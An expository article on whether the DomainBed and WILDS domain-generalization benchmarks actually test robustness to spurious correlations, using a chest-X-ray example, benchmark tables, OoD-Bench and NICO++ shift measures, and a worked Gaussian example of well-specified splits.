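# Do DomainBed and WILDS Test Robustness to Spurious Correlations?

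## The two benchmark suites and the result that called them into question

DomainBed and WILDS are public collections of datasets for testing whether a machine learning model still works on data from a source missing from its training data. The field that studies this problem is called domain generalization. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera location or one drawing style. Researchers use these two suites more than any others to compare training methods intended to ignore associations that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. From the first comparisons, ordinary training did about as well as the methods designed to improve on it.

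The Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which researchers trained a model to recognize a collapsed lung on X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert after diagnosing the condition, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. This cue works very well on the X-rays in the dataset, but it fails for undiagnosed patients, who most need the model, because they don't have the tube yet.

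Suppose the X-rays come from three hospitals, A, B and C, and a researcher trains a model on A and B. New X-rays from A and B are in-distribution (ID) data, and X-rays from C, which was not used in training, are out-of-distribution (OOD) data. A choice of training and test domains is called a split. The tube might predict the diagnosis very reliably at A, slightly less reliably at B, and not at all at C if C takes its X-rays before treatment. This is a spurious correlation, an association between a feature and the label that can change from one domain to another. It can hold throughout the training data, as it does here at A and B. The appearance of the collapsed lung is a domain-general feature because its relation to the label is the same at every hospital.

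The ordinary way to train a model is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the n training examples and searches for the predictor f with the lowest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the prediction f(xᵢ) is from the true label yᵢ. Using the tube lowers the average loss, and the formula has no term that penalizes it, so a model trained with ERM will use the tube.

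### What the specialized algorithms do differently

A domain generalization algorithm is a training method meant to beat ERM on unseen domains. Most such algorithms use information about which domain each example came from, which ERM ignores, but they use it in different ways.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats a network as a featurizer, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier, which turns those numbers into a label. IRM adds a penalty to the training loss when the best classifier for one domain differs from the best classifier for another. In the hospital example, the best classifier gives the tube a large weight at A and a smaller one at B, so a featurizer that includes the tube in its output incurs the penalty. The lung's appearance adds no penalty because its best weight is the same at both hospitals.

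Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the loss on the training domain where the model currently does worst, rather than the average loss over all examples. At each training step, the DomainBed implementation multiplies each domain's weight by an exponential of that domain's loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and trains on the weighted sum of the losses. A model that relies on the tube does badly at the hospital where the tube is least reliable, so that hospital gets more and more weight.

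Feature alignment trains the network to produce features with the same distribution in every domain. CORAL (correlation alignment) does this by penalizing differences between domains in the means and covariances of the last layer's features. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) use a second, adversarial network for the same purpose. If stains or scanner brightness differ between hospitals, alignment discourages the network from encoding them. But plain alignment does not use the labels, so it does not directly discourage reliance on a cue that is equally common at every hospital but goes with different diagnoses from one hospital to another.

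### DomainBed

By 2020 the field had dozens of such algorithms, and papers reported gains for them using different datasets, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to run them all under the same conditions. DomainBed contains seven image classification datasets. Within each dataset, it holds out each domain in turn, trains on the others, and measures accuracy on the held-out domain, which gives 31 splits in all. For every algorithm and split, it tries 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the strength of a penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the entire study three times with new random choices.

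The table gives accuracies that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) report in the conference version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained 58,000 models for this version, which covers fourteen algorithms, up from nine in the first draft. Each figure is the average accuracy, in percent, over the hidden domains of one dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | What varies between domains | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
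|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 2 | how digit color goes with the label (3 domains) | 51.5 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 51.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 10 | rotation of the digits, 0 to 75 degrees (6) | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | 5 | which photo collection the image is from (4) | 77.5 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 78.8 |
| PACS | 7 | art, cartoon, photo, sketch (4) | 85.5 | 83.5 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| Office-Home | 65 | art, clipart, product image, real photo (4) | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
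| Terra Incognita | 10 | location of a wildlife camera (4) | 46.1 | 47.6 | 43.2 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | 345 | clipart, infographic, painting, quick drawing, photo, sketch (6) | 40.9 | 33.9 | 33.3 | 41.5 |
| Average | | | 66.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 67.5 |

ERM averages 66.6%, and CORAL, the best of the fourteen algorithms, averages only 0.9 points more. IRM and Group DRO, the two methods with the most explicit rationale for resisting spurious correlations, score below ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared their ERM with the best published result on each of four datasets, whichever method it came from, and ERM still had the higher average, 81.9% to 81.6%.

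Part of ERM's strength came from a larger network. The researchers started from ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on the large ImageNet photo collection, whereas some earlier papers had used the smaller ResNet-18. The larger network alone added close to four points. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* allows that some of the competitors might overtake ERM with stronger implementations. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that the usual definition of the task does not cover pretrained weights, although they can leak information about the test domain into training.

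A second reason for the near ties is that most of the algorithms include ERM as a special case. For example, IRM with a penalty of zero is ERM. Anyone tuning these algorithms can therefore always fall back to ERM's performance, so the results depend heavily on how the tuning is done.

Twenty hyperparameter settings give twenty models, and a researcher has to pick one without looking at the test domain. DomainBed implements three model selection rules, meaning three ways to make that choice:

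- Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of each training domain and picks the model with the best accuracy on those held-out examples. The rule makes sense if the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation works within the training domains. It hides each of them in turn, trains on the rest, and picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the hidden ones. The assumption is that training and test domains come from one common pool of domains.
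- Test-domain validation, or the oracle, picks the model with the best accuracy on data from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard this as a valid way to benchmark, and they limit it to one look per hyperparameter setting.

The figures in the table use training-domain validation. ERM's average falls to 63.2% under leave-one-domain-out validation and rises to 68.7% with the oracle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any of the rules. This often-repeated claim is slightly overstated, because CORAL reaches 65.0% under leave-one-domain-out validation, a lead of 1.8 points. The error matters little, since they also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant.

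Colored MNIST, a version of the MNIST set of handwritten digits, is the only dataset in the suite designed specifically to make models fail if they rely on a spurious correlation. The shape of the digit gives the right label 75% of the time. Its color, red or blue, agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another, and only 10% in the third. Color is a better cue than shape in the first two domains, but the correlation reverses in the third. A model that learns from the first two domains to use only color will therefore get 10% right on the third. ERM scored 10.0% there in the 2020 draft, compared with 72.7% and 73.2% when each of the other domains was held out instead.

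With training-domain validation, IRM did no better on the reversed domain, at 10.1%. With the oracle, it reached 65.2% and ERM reached 30.0%. Using color improves accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, so training-domain validation selects IRM settings that leave the penalty ineffective. The choice of training domains matters just as much. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When color agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new domain, accuracy on the worst domain stayed far below accuracy on the typical one. When the link between color and label was reversed in the new domain too, accuracy on the worst domain came much closer to the rest.

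### WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had doubts about their own datasets. They questioned why anyone should expect a network to classify cartoons after seeing only photographs, and pointed out that anyone who wanted a cartoon classifier could easily label a few cartoons. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) provided that test and nine others in *WILDS*.

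WILDS defines its domains using metadata: the hospital that prepared a tissue slide, the camera that took a photo, the year and region of a satellite image, or the user who wrote a review. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each application and set three conditions for a dataset. The shift had to resemble one found in deployment, the training data had to span several domains with domain labels that an algorithm could use, and ERM had to do substantially worse OOD than ID. They also considered other realistic shifts, including driving scenes from different locations and police stops in different places, but excluded them because performance hardly dropped.

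Some of the datasets test models on entirely new domains, as DomainBed does. CivilComments, a collection of online comments, instead tests them on kinds of comment that appeared in training but may have been rare, which Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift. Its metric is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Groups are defined by the label and the demographic identity that a comment mentions. Other datasets mix the two settings. The metrics in the table below differ from row to row, so scores can't be compared across rows, but higher is always better.

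| Dataset | What the model predicts | Domain (number) | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD | Best alternative, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | animal species in a photo | camera trap (323) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 (CORAL) |
| Camelyon17 | tumor in a tissue patch | hospital (5) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 (Group DRO) |
| RxRx1 | genetic treatment of cells | experimental batch (51) | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 (CORAL) |
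| OGB-MolPCBA | lab assay results of a molecule | structural family (120,084) | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 (Group DRO) |
| GlobalWheat | position of wheat heads | photo session at one site (47) | 63.3 | 49.6 | 47.9 (Group DRO) |
| CivilComments | whether a comment is toxic | identity mentioned (16) | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 (Group DRO) |
| FMoW | land use in a satellite image | year and region (16 × 5) | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 (CORAL) |
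| PovertyMap | wealth from a satellite image | country, urban or rural (23 × 2) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 (CORAL) |
| Amazon | star rating of a review | reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 (Group DRO) |
| Py150 | next token of program code | code repository (8,421) | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 (CORAL and Group DRO) |

A model can score lower in a new domain simply because the task is harder there. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to detect where they grow densely, even for a model trained on the densest fields. To separate this difficulty from the effect of the shift, Koh and colleagues trained a second model, where they had enough data, on a mixture that included the test domains and scored it on those domains. The ID column gives this score for GlobalWheat, RxRx1, FMoW and PovertyMap, so the gaps on these four datasets are not just due to harder test data. For Camelyon17 and iWildCam, the ID figure comes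 from held-out data in the training domains, which is a weaker control.

WILDS compared CORAL, IRM and Group DRO with ERM, tuning all of them on validation domains that overlapped with neither the training nor the test domains. On eight of the ten datasets, no alternative reached ERM's average score. (The GlobalWheat comparison used a slightly different test set, on which ERM scored 51.2.) IRM sometimes scored far below ERM, with 8.2 against 29.9 on RxRx1 and 15.1 against 31.0 on iWildCam. CORAL's small lead on iWildCam is hard to distinguish from noise. Camelyon17 scores vary so much between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points for ERM, that rankings on it are unreliable.

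CivilComments is the exception. Here Koh and colleagues had a specific spurious correlation in mind, since earlier work had found that toxicity classifiers associate mentions of certain demographic groups with toxicity. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. IRM and CORAL gained about ten points each, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to their implementation, which showed the model the minority groups more often. Even 70.0% is far below ERM's average accuracy of 92.2%.

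### Three ways to read the result

Researchers came to largely accept ERM's success. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) took it as a starting point and looked for a theory to explain it. But what the result means is much less settled, and at least three interpretations fit the numbers above.

The simplest interpretation is that the algorithms do not work. On this view, their motivations are appealing, but in a fair test they offer no improvement over well-tuned ERM. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) summarizes the history similarly, and credits DomainBed with discovering that earlier gains came mostly from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves claimed less. They wrote that a negative finding holds only for the setting in which it was obtained, and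 left readers to judge how relevant their setting was.

The algorithms may be sound but have too few training domains, since a DomainBed split has only two to five. An algorithm that looks for cues whose meaning changes between domains can only find changes that appear in the training domains. If the chest tube accompanies a collapsed lung equally often at hospitals A and B, the algorithm can't distinguish it from a domain-general feature, and penalizing differences between A and B won't remove it. Koh and colleagues hoped that WILDS would help because most of its datasets have far more domains, but IRM and Group DRO still did poorly on iWildCam, which has over 200 training cameras.

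The remaining possibility is that relying on a spurious correlation doesn't hurt an algorithm's score on the test. Suppose hospital C, like A and B, takes many of its X-rays after treatment. The tube then predicts a collapsed lung at C as well as it did in training, and ERM passes the test with the tube as its main cue. An algorithm that had learned to ignore the tube would get no credit for it, and might even score lower because it gave up a cue that works. In that case, we can't tell from a tie with ERM whether an algorithm resists spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Koyejo and colleagues argued in their 2025 audit that this is true of most of the two suites. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had hinted at the problem in the first draft of the DomainBed paper, where they remarked that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes which images appear but probably not which label belongs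 to an image.

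## Which kinds of distribution shift the datasets contain

A distribution shift is any difference between training and test data. Under many such shifts, the chest tube would be as useful a cue at hospital C as it was in training.

### Four changes with one name

Suppose half of the X-rays at A and B show a collapsed lung. A tube appears in 90% of those and in 10% of the healthy ones, so a model that looks only at the tube gets 90% right. Four things could be different at C:

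- New appearance: C's scanner produces darker images. Tubes still go with collapsed lungs as often as before, so a model that can still make out the tube keeps its 90%.
- Changed class frequencies: only one X-ray in ten at C shows a collapsed lung. If tubes are as common as before among the sick and among the healthy, the tube model still gets 90% right.
- Changed group proportions: a group is a combination of label and attribute, such as a collapsed lung without a tube. That group makes up 5% of the training data, and the tube model gets all of it wrong. If half of C's collapsed-lung patients have no tube yet, accuracy falls to 70%.
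- A changed link between a feature and the label: C takes its X-rays before treating collapsed lungs, and its surgeons use chest tubes after heart operations. If 10% of collapsed lungs and 90% of healthy ones now come with a tube, the tube model gets 10% right.

Only a change in group proportions or in the link between the tube and the diagnosis makes the tube less predictive of the diagnosis. A change of scanner may well lower the accuracy of a model that relies on the tube, but it may lower the accuracy of one that uses the lung by just as much. A change in class frequencies can move the overall score if the tube is wrong more often for one class, but it can't change the accuracy within either class.

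Changes in group proportions overlap with changes in the link between a feature and the label, since reversing that link also changes the group sizes. Researchers test the two differently. For group proportions, they usually report worst-group accuracy. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a training set with 90% of cows on grass and 90% of camels on sand, where the group to watch is cows on sand. For a changed link, researchers need a domain where the feature goes with a different label, as color does in Colored MNIST.

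In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) compared the effect of new values of an irrelevant feature with the effect of changing its correlation with the label. They trained six networks to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photos, with hair color as the irrelevant feature. When the networks were trained on blond and black hair and tested on brown and gray hair, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8%. When hair color was correlated with gender in training and the correlation changed in the test, average accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3%. But on a four-color version of Colored MNIST, new colors alone cut accuracy from 93.9% to 37.9%, so a large drop in out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't prove that a correlation has changed.

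If every image is labeled with the attribute, anyone can check by counting whether the link between attribute and class has changed. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) uses the share of training examples whose class label and attribute agree, where 0.5 means no correlation. For the tube, that share would be 0.9. But DomainBed's images are labeled only with a class and a domain, not with attributes such as whether there is grass in the picture.

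### How OoD-Bench measures the shifts

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, estimate the shifts without attribute labels. They assume that the label depends on some features of an image, such as the shape of an animal, and never on the rest, such as background or drawing style. Let z be a value of those irrelevant features, with density p(z) in the training data and q(z) in the test data. Let S be the set of values that occur in only one of the two, and T the set of values that occur in both. Then

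D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Diversity shift, D_div, adds up the features that are new or missing in the test data. Correlation shift, D_cor, covers only features that appear in both the training and test data, and measures how much the probability of each label y given the feature changes between them. A square-root term in D_cor gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset. Both measures run from 0 to 1. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction between diversity and correlation shift.

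If two colors each appear on half of the digits, and color agrees with the label 10% of the time in training and 90% in the test, each color contributes ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8 to the integral, and D_cor is half of their sum, 0.8. Diversity shift is zero because both colors appear in both training and test. Ye and colleagues estimated D_cor for this case and got 0.67. When they lowered the agreement in the test to 50%, where the formula gives 0.4, they got 0.34. Both estimates are somewhat low but in the right order.

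D_cor measures the size of a change but not its direction. If a color agrees with the label 70% of the time in training, D_cor is 0.2 whether agreement in the test data falls to 50% or rises to 90%. In the second case, a model that uses color does better OOD than ID. A split is well specified only if using the spurious correlation lowers OOD accuracy, so a positive D_cor doesn't establish that a split is well specified.

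To estimate the two quantities, Ye and colleagues first train a network to predict from an image and its label whether the image comes from the training or the test environment. They sample every class equally often within each environment to remove differences in class frequency. The network reduces each image to eight numbers that help to tell the environments apart. They then fit a smooth density to these numbers for each environment, treat a value as unshared where either density is close to zero, and approximate the integrals with 10,000 random draws. The table gives averages over five runs.

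| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |

Researchers deliberately introduced the correlation shift in the last three datasets. For NICO, a set of animal and vehicle photos, Ye and colleagues chose images so that animals were mostly in forests and on grass in training, and mostly on snow and beaches in the test. In CelebA, they made hair color, the label, correlated with gender in training but not in the test. For the datasets with zero correlation shift, researchers simply took images from different sources. Some researchers still use these datasets to test remedies for spurious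 correlations. In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) motivate their method with the example of camels that always stand in deserts, and evaluate it on datasets that include PACS and Office-Home.

The zeros are evidence that these suites can't test for spurious correlations, but weaker evidence than they seem. The table covers five of DomainBed's seven datasets and only one of the ten in WILDS. For that one, Camelyon17, the estimated diversity shift exceeds its theoretical maximum of 1 and has a very large error.

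The zeros also result partly from how the method works. A network can tell a sketch from a photo by style alone, so the features it learns hardly overlap between the two, and T is nearly empty. D_cor is summed over T, so it will be close to zero even if the correlations changed. Ye and colleagues kept the link between red or green and the digits fixed at its reversed setting, added different amounts of blue to the training and test digits, and found that the estimated correlation shift fell as the difference in blue grew. They regard this trade-off as a consequence of the definitions. A correlation shift of 0.00 for PACS therefore means that the method found none among the features that the training and test data share, and there may be very few of those.

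The estimator does find correlation shift in some natural data. ImageNet-V2, a newer ImageNet test set that looks almost the same as the original, gets 0.49, close to the value for Colored MNIST. Nobody chose the feature responsible for this shift, and the estimate doesn't show which feature it is.

### Which algorithms beat ERM on each kind

Ye and colleagues also ran ERM and fifteen other algorithms on seven of the datasets. The diversity group consists of PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, and the correlation group consists of Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO. An algorithm scores +1 on a dataset if its accuracy exceeds ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it falls below ERM's by more than that, and 0 otherwise.

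| Algorithm | Score, diversity group | Mean accuracy (%) | Score, correlation group | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | 71.1 | −1 | 61.4 |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7 | −1 | 68.5 |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4 | −2 | 62.0 |
| ERM | 0 | 70.5 | 0 | 63.1 |
| CORAL | 0 | 69.5 | −1 | 61.5 |
| IRM | −1 | 70.3 | 0 | 73.0 |
| VREx | −1 | 70.0 | +1 | 71.7 |
| Group DRO | −1 | 68.9 | +1 | 63.7 |

RSC, MMD and SagNet beat ERM on diversity shift but lose to it on correlation shift, while VREx and Group DRO do the reverse. RSC suppresses the features a network relies on most, MMD is a relative of CORAL, SagNet discourages reliance on image style, and VREx penalizes differences in loss between training domains. No algorithm beats ERM on both kinds of shift. These results would explain why averages over DomainBed come out nearly equal, and why IRM and Group DRO do poorly on a suite with little correlation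 shift.

I wouldn't rely much on this pattern, and Ye and colleagues say it is unclear whether there is a compelling one.

The scores don't reflect the size of a difference. CORAL gets +1 on PACS for a lead of 0.1 points, and IRM gets the same score on Colored MNIST for a lead of 30 points. MMD scores +2 in the diversity group although its mean accuracy there is below ERM's.

In the correlation group, VREx and Group DRO get their +1 entirely from Colored MNIST, where Ye and colleagues selected models with data from the test domain. On CelebA, the best algorithm reaches 87.5% and ERM reaches 87.2%. On NICO, the best algorithm, RSC, reaches 74.3% and ERM reaches 72.1%. Both datasets contain a correlation shift by design, yet the algorithms nearly tie with ERM. This supports the simplest reading of the DomainBed result, that the algorithms don't work well. Ye and colleagues conclude that most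 of them remain vulnerable to spurious correlations. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), however, predicts that methods that use group information will do well on CelebA, because the spurious signal there is simple and shifts strongly. It describes DomainBed's shifts as subtler and harder to learn from.

### Why NICO++ gives older datasets a high concept shift

In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) measured some of the same datasets and got results that seem to contradict OoD-Bench. The NICO++ dataset, a successor to NICO, has more than 200,000 photos of 80 categories in settings such as water, grass or dim light. To compare it with older datasets, the researchers distinguish covariate shift, a change in which images appear, from concept shift, a change in which label a given image has.

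Their measure of covariate shift looks for the two classifiers h₁ and h₂ whose disagreement with each other differs most between training and test data:

M_cov = sup |L_tr(h₁, h₂) − L_te(h₁, h₂)|

The measures of concept shift compare the labeling rule of the training data, f_tr, with that of the test data, f_te. L_tr and L_te are the average disagreement between the two rules on training and test images, respectively. These averages may differ, so M_min is the lower one and M_max the higher.

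| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, lower | Concept shift, higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 |

Zhang and colleagues estimate a concept shift of 0.43 to 0.54 for PACS, while OoD-Bench estimates a correlation shift of 0.00. The labeling rule can hardly have changed for half of the images, since a sketch of a dog has the label "dog", just like a photo of one. Because the true rules are unknown, Zhang and colleagues train one model on the training domains and another on the test domains, then test each on the other's images. A model trained on photos mislabels many sketches because it has never seen one, and these errors count as concept shift. The high values for older datasets therefore mostly reflect differences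 in how the images look.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that any model's test error is at least M_max − M_cov minus its training error. With the PACS figures, a model with no training error should get at least 21% of the test images wrong, but ERM in DomainBed got only 14.5% wrong. DomainBed used different splits and a pretrained network, so this result doesn't refute the theorem, but it too suggests that a better network can overcome a good deal of the estimated concept shift.

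Zhang and colleagues conclude from their bounds that a good benchmark has large covariate shift and small concept shift. Such a benchmark can still contain changed correlations, because concept shift is a change in how the whole image relates to its label. If the same X-ray meant "collapsed" at A and "healthy" at C, no algorithm could succeed at both. But the correlation between the tube and the diagnosis can change while every X-ray keeps the same label, and a test for spurious correlations needs that kind of change.

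NICO++ can test robustness to spurious correlations. In one of its settings, a context may be correlated with one class in training and another in testing. ERM scored 74.2% in this setting, and the best algorithm scored 77.4%. In a setting built without that kind of correlation, ERM scored 78.0% and the best algorithm scored 79.6%. The lead over ERM is twice as large in the first setting, though the two settings also use different contexts for testing.

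### The objection from the creators of Spawrious

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, a benchmark of generated dog photos, criticize the older suites more directly. They want a test in which a background that goes with a class in training goes against it in the test:

corr_train > 0 and corr_test < 0

By this standard, they find that DomainBed tests domain generalization but not robustness to spurious correlations, except in Colored MNIST, which tests both. They consider Colored MNIST too simple to stand in for real photos. They also rule out WILDS, because it sets up no explicit correlation between environments and labels. Their example is FMoW, a dataset of satellite images. Land use differs between African and other regions, so a model could learn to guess the label from the look of a region. But the test images come from the same regions some years later, and nothing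 reverses the pattern, so guessing by region would probably still help the model.

The point about FMoW is convincing, but FMoW is only one of ten datasets, and the worst-group score in CivilComments does penalize reliance on a spurious correlation. Lynch and colleagues' condition is also stricter than necessary. If the tube has zero correlation with the label at hospital C, a model that relies on it already does badly there, even without a reversal.

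They also put NICO among the datasets with no spurious correlation, while Ye and colleagues measured a correlation shift of 0.24 in it. They disagree because Ye and colleagues selected images for their own version of NICO, which reverses a correlation, unlike the published version. Classifying a dataset as a whole can therefore give the wrong answer for a particular split.

### Sketches, camera backgrounds and tissue stain

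A useful question in each case below is whether the feature that varies between domains predicts the label at all. None of the sources above reports how often each label occurs in each domain, so the answers are partly inferred.

Drawing style in PACS is a poor predictor of class. Every image in the sketch domain is a sketch, whether it shows a giraffe or a guitar, so style can't separate the classes within a domain. It could help across domains only if some classes were more common in one style than in another. But style affects other cues. Gray skin may help a model recognize elephants in photos and paintings, but pencil sketches have no skin color. Testing on sketches could therefore hurt a model that relies on gray more than one that relies on the outline, which sketches preserve, even without a reversed correlation. OoD-Bench would classify this as diversity shift. When photos are the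 test domain, gray is a useful cue again.

*Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), which includes a case study on skin cancer, reports that models can rely less on spurious features when the test images show patterns unseen in training. If so, a test on unfamiliar images, such as sketches, could miss a model's reliance on spurious features in more familiar ones.

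Backgrounds at camera traps are a more likely source of spurious correlations. Each camera in Terra Incognita is fixed, so the background is much the same in every photo from one location and can't distinguish species there, but it can across locations. If 80% of the photos at one camera show raccoons and 80% at another show coyotes, a model that recognizes only the background gets 80% right. The background predicts the label because class frequencies differ between training domains. OoD-Bench samples all classes equally often within each environment, which removes these differences, so its value of zero for Terra Incognita is little evidence about whether the dataset contains this kind of correlation.

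The effect at a new camera is less clear because the scenery is new, so the learned association doesn't apply directly. The model may predict as it would for the training location that the new one most resembles, which improves accuracy if similar places have similar animals and reduces it otherwise. Other camera cues may remain useful. Gray infrared images are taken at night, and nocturnal species are nocturnal at every location, so an algorithm that learned to ignore the infrared look could lose accuracy.

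Tissue stain in Camelyon17 depends on the hospital. If tumors make up the same share of patches at every hospital, identifying the hospital from its stain doesn't help ERM predict the label. ERM's lower accuracy at the test hospital would then come from tumors that look different. If tumors make up a much larger share of patches at one hospital than at another, the stain does help predict the label, as the scenery does at a camera trap. Ye and colleagues mention that the hospitals differ in patient population as well as staining.

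Differences in staining between hospitals could also change the relationship between shade and label. Suppose tumor patches are usually darker than healthy ones within each hospital, because their cells are more densely packed. A model can then learn to classify patches above a certain darkness as tumors. At a hospital that stains everything more heavily, healthy tissue reaches that darkness too, so the same shade no longer goes with the same label. Checking for this would require comparing the shades of healthy and tumor patches at each hospital.

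## What it means for a benchmark to be well specified

The link between a feature and the label can change without making the feature harmful to use. Suppose chest tubes appear on 90% of the collapsed-lung X-rays at hospitals A and B, and on 85% of those at hospital C. A model that uses the tube loses a little accuracy at C, but it may still do better than a model that ignores the tube. A test for spurious correlations needs a change large enough that the model that ignores the feature does better.

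*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025) defines a split as well specified if the best predictor for the training data does worse out of distribution than the best predictor that uses only domain-general features. If the first predictor does equally well or better, the split is misspecified.

In symbols, let Z_dg be the domain-general features and Z_spu the spurious ones. Let f_all be the predictor with the highest accuracy on the training distribution when it may use both, and f_dg the one with the highest accuracy there when it may use only Z_dg. The split is well specified when

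acc_OOD(f_all) < acc_OOD(f_dg)

Both predictors are fixed before anyone looks at data from C. Stanford HAI describes misspecified benchmarks more loosely, as those where models that use every correlation in the training data still generalize well. But the inequality doesn't require f_all to do well at C. If f_all gets only 60% right there and f_dg gets 58%, the split is still misspecified.

### Two assumptions about the features

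The comparison is useful only if both kinds of feature help to predict the label in the training data. If tubes were as common on healthy X-rays as on sick ones, f_all would not use them, so the two predictors would be the same and would perform equally well at every hospital.

The other assumption is that neither kind of feature makes the other redundant. The tube must help predict the diagnosis even when the lung's appearance is already known, and vice versa. If the lung's appearance determined every diagnosis, the tube would add nothing, and the best predictor would not need it.

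*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), which proposes a way to exploit spurious features safely, uses a stricter condition called complementarity. It requires the two kinds of feature to be independent among examples with the same label in the same domain. Chest tubes probably violate this condition, since doctors are more likely to insert one when the collapse is large and easy to see. Both worked examples below still assume it because it makes the arithmetic much simpler.

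When both assumptions hold, f_all usually beats f_dg on ID data because it uses more information. On a well-specified split, it does worse than f_dg on OOD data. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore expect such splits not to show accuracy on the line, the tendency of models with higher ID accuracy to also have higher OOD accuracy.

### How far a correlation has to weaken

In this example, with numbers invented for illustration, the label y is +1 or −1, equally often. The domain-general feature has mean y, the spurious feature has mean t·y, and both have Gaussian noise with variance 1. In training t = 1, so the two features are equally reliable, and the best predictor outputs +1 if their sum is positive and −1 otherwise. In the test domain t can take any value.

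Multiplying the sum by y gives a number that is positive exactly when the predictor is right. This number has mean 1 + t and variance 2, so the accuracy is Φ((1 + t)/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The domain-general feature alone gives an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%, in every domain.

| t in the test domain | Spurious feature alone (%) | Both features (%) | Domain-general feature alone (%) | Well specified? |
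|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 90.3 | 94.8 | 84.1 | no |
| 1, as in training | 84.1 | 92.1 | 84.1 | no |
| 0.7 | 75.8 | 88.5 | 84.1 | no |
| 0.2 | 57.9 | 80.2 | 84.1 | yes |
| 0 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 84.1 | yes |
| −1 | 15.9 | 50.0 | 84.1 | yes |

Using the spurious feature lowers accuracy once t falls below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, where (1 + t)/√2 = 1. The correlation must weaken a lot for this to happen, but it need not disappear or reverse. At t = 0.2 the feature is still positively correlated with the label, yet using it lowers accuracy by four points. *Spawrious* requires the correlation to change sign, which would exclude this split.

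The row for t = 0.7 matters more for the existing suites. The shift lowers the model's accuracy from 92.1% to 88.5%, but a model that didn't use the spurious feature would score 4.4 points below that. Every dataset in WILDS had to show a drop in accuracy under shift, but even a large drop can't establish that a split is well specified, because it doesn't measure how well a model would have done without the spurious feature.

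The threshold of 0.41 depends on how strong the correlation was in training. If the spurious feature has mean a·y in training instead of y, the best predictor gives it a weight of a, and the split is well specified when

t/a < 1/(1 + √(1 + a²))

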